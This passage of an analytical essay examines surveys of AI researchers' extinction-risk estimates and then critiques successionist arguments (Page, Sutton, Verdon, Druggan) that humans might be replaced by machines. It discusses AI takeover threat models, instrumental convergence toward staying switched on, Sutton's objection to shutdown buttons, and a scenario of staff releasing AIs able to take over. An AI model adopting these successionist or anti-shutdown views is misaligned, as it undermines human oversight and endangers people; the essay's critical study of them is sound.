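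This is the nearest thing to survey evidence that fatalism encourages racing, because the same people answered a question about inevitability and a question about speed. But researchers could give the same answers without being fatalistic or wanting to race. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and Tech Brew points out that the question set no date, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2200 could agree that it is inevitable. That researcher might think that stopping is possible but that nobody will ever want to stop for good. Similarly, an enthusiast who sees little danger could want maximum speed for reasons unrelated to racing.

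Optimism may well explain both answers. Tech Brew notes that the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. People who are impressed by AI tend to expect it to succeed and to want its benefits soon. Wanting AI soon could also lead people to see it as inevitable, since they may find it comfortable to believe that nobody could have prevented it.

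O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who disagreed, while 2% named hype, against 10%. These results don't show that anyone in the survey feared AGI, thought it inevitable and wanted to develop it as fast as possible. Of every 100 people who thought AGI inevitable, about five named existential risk or alignment and at least 43 did not support maximum speed, so all five could be among the 43.

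The team could check how far the two groups overlap, although only about 126 people in the whole survey named existential risk. Even a large overlap would not show why frightened researchers want speed. They may think that a rival would otherwise develop the technology first, or may hope that AI will cure a sick parent, and their survey answers would be the same in either case.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' real-world effects. Since 51% thought AGI inevitable, at least a third of that group must also hold creators responsible. Quite a few researchers who believe AGI is inevitable therefore do not accept this as an excuse for other people, though they may still use it as what Tristan Harris calls an "ethical off-ramp" for themselves.

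### Three percent, or ten

The most quoted result from the UCL survey is that only about 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. It comes from 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

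Existential risk, with "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as the example, came to 3.4%. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though these worries are closely related to it. The four categories add up to 10.4%, almost level with malicious use, but an answer could fall into more than one category, so their combined share could be anywhere from 4.0% to 10.4%.

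Some answers in these categories are not about catastrophe. The example for alignment and control concerns people making high-stakes decisions with systems whose aims they cannot check, which could include a bank's use of AI. One answer under advanced AI was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which is hardly a worry. But the example for disempowerment describes humans losing out as AI systems grow more capable and more general, which is much closer to a permanent loss of control than to an everyday harm. The share who worried most about catastrophe was probably above 3.4% but clearly below 10.4%.

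Combining categories would also increase the share of answers that mention other worries. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. No fair grouping of the answers would make catastrophe the main worry of most researchers, though regrouping can easily make it look two or three times as common.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Karanam also says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI, but still reads the results as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

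That reading is right about what researchers spend their time worrying about, but it can't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who sees misinformation every day and thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction some decades from now could sensibly name misinformation when asked for a single worry. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence, but an answer about a single worry is too little evidence for that conclusion.

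Karanam found that the 3% share was similar in academia and industry, but that researchers at firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. We would expect this if many people in industry build AI because they think the danger is small. "Industry" here includes any company whose staff post AI papers, so the result is not specific to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Asking for a probability

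In autumn 2023 Grace and colleagues sent a survey to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI research venues. About 15% responded. The team randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of the question about extinction. The broadest asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covered only catastrophes that result from human inability to control AI, and the third covered only those within the next 100 years.

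*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 answers to the question with the broadest wording. The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

A median of 5% makes the behaviour of many researchers less puzzling. In the decision model's original table, building AI is better than stopping whenever the risk is below about 9%, so a typical respondent could support building it without being motivated by fatalism, money or transcendence. Many people would still refuse a 5% risk of extinction whatever the benefits. The motives that need explaining are those of the researchers who gave 30% or 50%, whom the median doesn't describe.

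AI Impacts published its 2024 survey in September 2026. Alexander describes the 1,580 respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. He reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, so the median must be at least 10%. At a 10% risk, building scores −10 in the table and stopping scores 0, so by the typical respondent's estimate, stopping now scores slightly higher than building. In the same survey, 72% said the field should give safety research a higher priority.

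The apparent doubling of the median in a year may be partly or wholly due to question wording. One of the 2023 wordings already had a median of 10%, and Alexander does not say which version his figure refers to. He guesses that current numbers would be higher still, which is plausible after the events of 2026.

Other surveys suggest that many AI researchers see both great danger and great benefit in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey in which Luye Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. This was the largest group, twice the size of the one that was simply positive. Sun likewise heard from researchers who admitted the risks and hoped that AI would end disease. In another survey, of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems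 with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The frontier labs are therefore pursuing a goal that most of these researchers would not put first.

Opinion on how fast AI should progress is less settled. The Decoder reported that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey about 35% of respondents wanted faster progress, about 35% wanted slower, and 27% were content with the pace. "Much faster" had 15.6% support, three times as much as "much slower". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys' wordings differ too much to measure a trend, but a majority for slowing down would be new. It would also make it harder to explain researchers' continued work on AI by low estimates of risk alone.

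### Do unworried researchers know the arguments?

Field's survey tests a simpler explanation, that many researchers have never looked closely at the case for worrying. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. He had the language model Claude extract objections to AI safety from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews, then turned the main ones into statements for respondents to rate.

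Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For *instrumental convergence* the figure was 63%. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the argument that a machine could be dangerous without anyone intending it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the term, which does not match its own detailed results.)

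Field found that respondents' beliefs clustered around two views of AI. Those who saw it as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that AGI should come soon. Those who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted more caution. The first group knew less about safety research, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with its concepts.

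Ignorance could therefore explain why some researchers are calm, although Häggström was right to rule it out for the leaders who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of their job, and Field recruited most of those in his survey through a Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. Even a few of them could strengthen the correlation considerably.

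Larger samples suggest a weaker effect. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reports in the organization's *FAQ* on its methods that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Teaching researchers what instrumental convergence means might raise their estimates a little, but it probably would not make many optimists pessimistic.

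Field's respondents also disagreed less than the two clusters suggest. Of them, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. On average, people in industry disagreed most strongly with that statement, even though they were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. But fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so one or two different answers could have changed the group's averages.

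### The dispute over framing

The UCL and AI Impacts teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating AI researchers as experts who can predict the future. They say asking for a probability of extinction conceals how diverse and uncertain researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

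Others share these doubts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had declined to take part in the 2023 survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not answer requests for extra work from strangers. She noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that it would attract junior people and people eager to be heard.

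AI Impacts replies that worried researchers had little chance to select themselves into the survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also paid people to respond, which should attract some who do not care about the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and even if the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried people, the median would still be 5%. Half the respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before extinction came up, so the criticism that the survey left no room for other concerns is not quite fair.

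These replies deal well with people who dropped out but less well with the 85% who never took part. The best evidence about that 85% is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5%, since people with no interest in extinction are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about it. This answers the charge of bias but strengthens the UCL team's other objection, because a 5% estimate from someone who can't remember ever thinking about superhuman machines may be close to what Lohn calls ignorance.

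Selection can also make a sample seem less worried than the population it is meant to represent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since optimists are more likely to choose the field. Selection can have a very large effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a version of the 2023 question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean, although the event took place more than two years later and the question was worded slightly differently.

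AI Impacts criticizes the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, the lack of any reported effort to measure who didn't respond, its opaque choice of population, and the exclusion of 20% of completed responses. The low response rate is the serious problem, because nobody knows how the people who didn't respond differ from those who did. The choice of population is no longer opaque, since the 2026 paper explains how the team chose which authors to survey. The paper also says that the team kept only completed responses from people who had given consent, which probably explains the exclusions.

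Question wording can change the answers even in a perfectly representative sample. In 2023, the median answer was 10% for one of the narrower AI Impacts questions and 5% for the broadest. These answers are inconsistent, since AI cannot be more likely to cause extinction in one particular way than to cause it at all. Because the survey team assigned the wordings at random, the wording probably caused the difference. Mentioning the inability to control AI, or setting a deadline, may help people picture the disaster.

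AI Impacts also discusses a far larger effect, which Karger and colleagues found in 2023. They showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. If the same were true of AI researchers, their 5% would mean something like 1 in 20 million, and hardly anyone in the field would be accepting a high risk. Grace doubts this, because people who mean a tiny number but feel obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that people who have thought longer about the risk do not give lower estimates. Her first point is convincing, but it would be worth repeating the experiment with researchers at frontier labs.

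Survey results depend just as much on how large a disaster counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a stock market can lose in a day. This low threshold helps explain why the estimates sound far worse than anything AI Impacts found.

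Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and should count only as rough estimates, and that it is unclear what respondents have in mind. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and she thinks literal extinction may be a small part of the total. Newspapers that report a "5% chance of extinction" therefore probably overstate what researchers believe.

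The two surveys are compatible, since half of AI researchers could put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more while only a few name it as their greatest worry. The AI Impacts results are better evidence of how much danger researchers think there is, while the UCL results better show how little they think about it. The UCL finding may matter more for explaining their motives, because someone who seldom thinks about a risk does not need a reason to accept it.

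### Why lab staff accept the risk

None of the surveys by UCL, AI Impacts or Field asked people at frontier labs why they build something that they think could cause a catastrophe. Most of the respondents were academics, with 77% of the UCL sample working at universities or research organisations. Most also thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of the people who run it. Because the respondents are independent of the companies, Alexander can cite them as evidence that the fear of AI is not a marketing trick, but their answers cannot explain why people inside the companies continue their work.

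*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter by employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This states the competitive explanation plainly, but people sign a letter as a whole, including sentences they would not have written themselves. Nobody knows how many colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign.

Two months later the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimony from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, who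 has worked for both companies, thought the labs exaggerate how purely this is a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. They all spoke under their own names, but Palisade sought out people who were worried, so the videos cannot show whether their views are typical.

A survey proposed in May 2026 would come closer to showing why researchers accept the risk. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests surveying researchers at frontier labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, about a pledge to walk out that would take effect only if enough others made it too. A researcher who builds AI only because rivals would carry on without them should be willing to sign, since a walkout large enough to include the rivals' staff would remove that reason. Someone who wants the money, or would accept the gamble for utopia,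 should refuse. People could also refuse because they fear losing a visa or distrust the other signatories, so the survey would also need a question about reasons.

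## People who would accept replacement by machines

A researcher's survey answer that the risk of extinction is 10% does not show whether the researcher dreads it. Successionists do not dread human extinction, or at least would accept it if the machines that took over were good enough. Several have defended this view under their own names, so their reasoning is much easier to examine than the co-founder's rumoured 80/20 bet.

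Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the idea of accepting replacement by machines in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, before any frontier lab existed. He expected intelligent robots to become humanity's descendants in everything but biology. People would benefit from the robots' work for a while and then, like elderly parents, fade away while their children made their own way in the universe. Moravec thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about humanity.

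The comparison of machines to children is comforting but weak. Parents die whether or not they have children, so a child who outlives them takes nothing from them. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, so machines that displaced it would deprive people of years of life and children they would otherwise have had.

The wish to become posthuman is easy to mistake for successionism. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers, rather than be displaced by new machines. Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out in that future too, because posthumans would find them useless and in the way, but someone who hopes to upload their mind need not agree.

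The other attitude is resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He is a fatalist rather than a successionist, since he told her "It's not my preferred outcome" but thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. He was more afraid that everyone would die.

### Page's quarrel with Musk

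The best-known successionist remark comes from a private argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk, which Musk described in April 2026 while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI.

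Musk had a motive to tell the story vividly. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk told the jury the insult was the reason OpenAI exists. In Roytburg's milder account of the same testimony, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously.

The physicist Max Tegmark described the quarrel between Musk and Page in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, years before anyone sued, so Musk did not invent it for the trial. Tegmark heard the two men argue at a party in July 2015. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces long extracts from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price that retells Tegmark's account. Page made a "passionate" case that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that it would be wrong to restrain digital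 minds. The extracts date the conversation to 2017, which must be a confusion with the book's publication, since OpenAI was founded in 2015. Tegmark isn't a neutral witness, because Musk gave $10 million to his Future of Life Institute in 2015.

We can therefore be fairly confident that Page defended digital life and accused Musk of speciesism. The claim that he would accept human extinction is less certain. *Obsolete* cites several sources for it, but the bluntest wording is Musk's, and in Tegmark's account Page sounds more like an optimist who expected free digital minds to turn out well. Page does not seem to have given his own version in public.

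Musk himself has since said something similar. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and that Dean Ball of OpenAI also took him to mean a successor species. That is the natural reading, but Musk doesn't say in the post what would happen to humanity afterwards, and a computer keeps its bootloader after starting up.

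### Does greater intelligence deserve to rule?

Page's insult contains a serious argument. Philosophers use "speciesism" to mean an unjustified preference for one's own species, by analogy with racism. If a machine could suffer, being made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its suffering. But this argument supports giving humans and machines equal consideration, which rules out letting humans die so that machines can take their place. To justify replacement, a successionist must also claim that the machines would matter more than humans do.

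People who would accept replacement by machines usually cite the machines' greater intelligence. Price reports that Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are. But we don't normally think that smarter people should have more power. A chess grandmaster gets one vote, like everyone else. Intelligence is also largely an ability to get what one wants, so a highly intelligent machine with terrible aims would be better at achieving them.

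A more careful version of the argument is that highly intelligent AIs would be better judges of right and wrong. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are "likelier to get the right answers to important moral questions". This would be a good reason to ask such AIs for advice, but obeying them would require some way to check that they act on the right answers as well as know them. Even if they would make excellent rulers, governing wisely would not require humans to disappear.

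### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Sutton, who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025, has made the fullest case that succession is inevitable. He gave it in four steps on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
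3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or "AI-enabled, augmented humans" will succeed us. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last deserve more doubt. The lack of a world government makes a lasting halt difficult but not impossible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody seems to have cloned a person since, although no single authority governs all the laboratories that might try. The fourth step links intelligence to power, but Sutton remarked that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bomb, and the physicists who built it had little either, despite their intelligence. The step is more plausible when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

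The argument also includes no date for succession. Even if succession were certain to come within 500 years, nobody would have a reason to bring it about in the next five, and waiting could allow time to learn how to do it safely.

Even a sound argument that succession is inevitable would not show that it is good. Everyone dies eventually, but this doesn't make death desirable or medicine pointless. Hendrycks quotes Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession". There would be little point in this advice unless people could affect when succession happens or what kind it is, and Sutton accepts that there are good and bad kinds.

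Sutton thinks replacement by machines is inevitable, but he also has separate reasons for welcoming it. He calls plants, animals and people replicators, because they make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. He says AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent things understand intelligence and deliberately build more of it. He ranks this among the four great stages of the universe, along with the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks we should be proud to have started it. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

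Sutton also objects to human control of AI out of concern for the machines. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK".

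Sutton's argument is weak because it judges replacement from "the point of view of the universe". As far as anyone knows, the universe has no point of view, and its great stages are great to people like Sutton who find them interesting. Patel made the more practical objection that a dissatisfied Russian in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it. He also said that even if AIs counted as our offspring, we would not hand power to our own descendants if we expected them to be Nazis.

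Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary. This is a large concession, because hardly anyone would volunteer for extinction. A voluntary succession would either leave humans alive or need the consent of billions. His agreement is hard to reconcile with "I think it would be OK", unless he regards consent as desirable but not essential.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, draws the same conclusion from physics. He helped to start *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, in 2022. In his theory, living things and civilizations are good at capturing energy and dispersing it as heat, so the laws of thermodynamics favour the growth of intelligence, and he thinks we should help it grow. Hendrycks quotes him as saying that "we should follow the 'will of the universe'" and that, for anyone seeking more intelligence in the universe, staying "perpetually anchored to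 the human form" is counterproductive.

Verdon's conclusion depends on wanting to maximize intelligence, and physics provides no reason to want that. Thermodynamics only describes what tends to happen. A forest fire disperses energy much faster than a forest does, but that is no reason to burn forests. A government that banned advanced AI would obey the laws of physics just as fully as a startup that built it, so the "will of the universe" is no reason to prefer one over the other. Evolution doesn't provide a reason either, since natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and that includes parasites such as tapeworms.

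Being an accelerationist is also weak evidence that someone would accept extinction. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* defines accelerationism as the view that we should develop AI as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it. A person could easily hold that view because they think AI is safe.

### A universe of happier minds

The most serious argument for replacement comes from *total utilitarianism*, the moral theory that we should maximize the sum of all happiness minus all suffering, whoever feels it. Digital minds might be able to feel far more pleasure than we can while using less energy, and there could be vastly more of them. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" in their paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If they are possible, the theory seems to imply that they should get nearly all resources.

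Michael Druggan, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, lost his job after defending a similar idea. Tech Issues Today reported that he left in July 2025 and attributed his departure to his posts about the philosophy of AI. Druggan belongs to what he calls the "worthy successor" movement. He insisted that nobody in it is anti-human, and that things other than humans can matter morally. By the standard of evidence discussed earlier, his opinion had a serious consequence for him, though he may not have expected it.

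PUPUWEB's *Is xAI’s Risky Firing Over AI Extinction Views Hurting Trust or Innovation?* reports that Druggan thought very advanced AI could matter more, morally, than humans. His example used the figure 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If an AI would matter that much, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it could feel anything would outweigh everybody alive, and the same would be true of any other imagined machine that someone claimed mattered as much. By this reasoning, the world should go to whoever claims the largest number, so the argument is probably mistaken somewhere, even if it is hard to say exactly where.

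With more modest numbers, the argument depends heavily on whether the successors would be conscious. *Unpicking Extinction* quotes Bostrom's description of a technologically advanced civilization that "lacks any type of being that is conscious or whose welfare has moral significance". It might build magnificent things, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. For a utilitarian, replacing humanity with such a civilization would be a total loss.

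Nobody knows how to tell whether the machines that replaced us would be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, wrote in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that the evidence does not justify extending rights based on consciousness to AI models. Others take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. The question matters to someone who wants more happiness in the universe, but someone who only wants more intelligence can ignore it.

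The decision model can show how confident a successionist would need to be that the machines replacing us would be conscious and flourishing. The builder faces a 20% risk of catastrophe, which now splits into two cases. In one, the machines are conscious and flourishing. In the other, they are not, and the score is still −1,000. Success still scores 100 and stopping still scores 0.

| Score if flourishing machines replace us | Chance of flourishing needed for building to beat stopping |
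|---|---|
| −100 | 67% |
| +100 | 55% |
| +10,000 | 5.5% |

To accept the risk, even a builder who thinks flourishing machines would be as good as a flourishing humanity needs a more than 50% chance that a catastrophe would produce such machines. The bottom row shows how quickly the required probability falls as the machines' imagined bliss increases.

These odds apply to machines that have escaped human control, not the machines their builders would have chosen. A commenter in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* argues that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue "arbitrary inscrutable goals" rather than anyone's wellbeing, so a person who wants blissful machines still has to solve alignment first. A misaligned system might look after its own wellbeing, as another commenter replies, but that would be a matter of luck.

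A utilitarian who cares about the very long term should be in no hurry. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Only people who want to see the result in their own lifetimes have strong reasons to rush, and total utilitarianism gives their wishes no special weight.

### The charge against utilitarians

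Hendrycks argues in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians are a greater danger than accelerationists. His reasons are that utilitarian thinking seems more common among the leaders of AI companies and that it sounds kind, so people can promote it without alarming anyone. He calls its influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government should eventually block it. He published the essay in September 2026 on AI Frontiers, a platform run by the centre he directs.

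In his scenario, the public votes to keep humans in charge of society, but utilitarians at an AI company believe their AIs would make better decisions and that human control would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness. They might be tempted to release AIs that could take over, accepting some risk of extinction for the sake of the larger good.

He cites quotations and personal connections as evidence. Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central organizations of *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the personality of Anthropic's models, was once married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Hendrycks adds that effective altruists have also held leading alignment jobs at OpenAI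 and DeepMind.

All this is good evidence that effective altruists have influence at AI companies, but poor evidence that anyone there would sacrifice humanity. Housemates and spouses often disagree about philosophy, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. He uses a theory they lean towards to predict what they would do under pressure. But most people who find a moral theory persuasive don't follow it to its strangest conclusions, and many treat a monstrous conclusion as a reason to doubt the theory.

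The quotations don't close this gap. Adelstein and Tom Davidson have both worked at the think tank Forethought, and neither is an example of a utilitarian inside an AI company. Davidson wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human. Hendrycks also objects to a compromise in Shulman and Bostrom's paper that would give super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. He likens the humans' situation to living in a terrarium, but in the future Shulman and Bostrom imagine, 0.01% would be vastly more than humanity has now. Their proposal shows that people who take the theory very seriously may still look for an arrangement that keeps humans alive and rich.

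Druggan's case also counts against part of the charge. Hendrycks presents him as an accelerationist who spoke openly and whose departure may explain why others keep quiet. But the view PUPUWEB describes is about moral significance, which puts him closer to the utilitarians. If so, the person known to have lost a job over successionism held the kind of opinion that Hendrycks says people can voice without controversy.

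The charge is still not absurd. Effective altruists have argued for years that impartial concern should extend to any being that can feel, and the original poster in the forum discussion agreed that some of them think as Hendrycks describes. Mills (November 2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. That is more direct evidence than a shared house, although wanting a wise machine to govern people is very different from wanting it to replace them.

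The people named in the essay do not seem to have answered it publicly. The closest is Dario Amodei's response to the November report. According to *Newsweek*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. Other effective altruists did reply to the essay. One forum commenter said the movement is concerned about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian can favour human survival because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as refuted because its conclusions are unwelcome, and said slave owners would have found them unwelcome too.

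Adelstein had already attacked the theory Hendrycks offers as a replacement. *Eigenism* weights a person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Adelstein argues that under this theory, creating huge numbers of extra copies of a suffering person would be barely bad, because the copies would divide a fixed amount of concern between them. If he is right, Eigenism has conclusions as strange as utilitarianism's. Most people who object to human extinction don't need either theory to do so.

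### How many people think this way

Hendrycks takes his figures from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival than humans and that we should therefore "just go extinct like almost all species eventually do". He estimates that about another 10% are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be "morally superior to humans" and the universe will be better without us.

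These figures are guesses from experience. In 2024 Critch wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seemed to feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. These colleagues weren't a random sample, and people may have been unusually willing to discuss extinction with someone who works on it. If the 5% and 10% groups are separate, they total 15%, which is above the top of his 2024 range.

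Critch also defines successionism broadly enough to include people who expect to die anyway and care more about their own projects, people angry about what humanity has done to the environment, and people who love an AI partner. Many of them would have no interest in the philosophical arguments. The 10% figure also doesn't measure support for utilitarianism, though Hendrycks's use of it implies that it does. Someone can think AIs will be morally better than us without wanting to maximize total happiness.

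Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that such talk is a staple of dinners and parties among AI researchers. He said that few people really believe it, but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Price also calls the position niche, and Sun said the same of the people she met who would prefer AI to be in charge. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* makes the situation sound much worse than Price's essay does. Sutton is open about his views, and he told Price that he could accept extinction under certain conditions, not that he hopes for it.

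Truthdig quotes an academic paper that calls this sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading AI researchers. Hendrycks was its lead author, so the paper isn't independent support for what he wrote in 2026.

Critch thinks a small minority who accept replacement could contribute to human extinction. He puts the chance that humanity will not survive AI at about 85%, and attributes 50 percentage points of that to a gradual process after AGI arrives, in which companies automate one industry after another until machines can run an economy that doesn't need people. He thinks between 1% and 10% of humans would knowingly tolerate this and would grow more powerful than everyone else as it continued, until it killed them too. Making AI obedient would not prevent this, because the AIs would be obeying people who don't mind the outcome.

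The number of successionists may also be growing. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the view appeals to people because thinking about AI risk is painful, and seeing replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable is a relief. This explanation fits the unnamed friend's report that executives fell back on such arguments when he pressed them, but not the case of Moravec, who was cheerful about his "mind children" decades before anyone could build one.

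## The hope of escaping death, and whether it is a religion

Unlike a successionist, who can accept a future with no human survivors, a person with a transcendence belief expects to be there to enjoy the future. They hope AI will cure ageing, upload their mind to a computer or merge them with a machine. They might accept a high risk from AI because they expect to die without it.

A cure for ageing would leave the patient the same person in a healthier body. Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a copy of it, but even if the copy believed it was the original person, that person might still be dead. Merging means connecting a living brain to AI, which avoids that problem, but the brain would keep ageing unless medicine improved too. Someone who only wants to stay alive should therefore care most about the cure.

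### Kurzweil's plan

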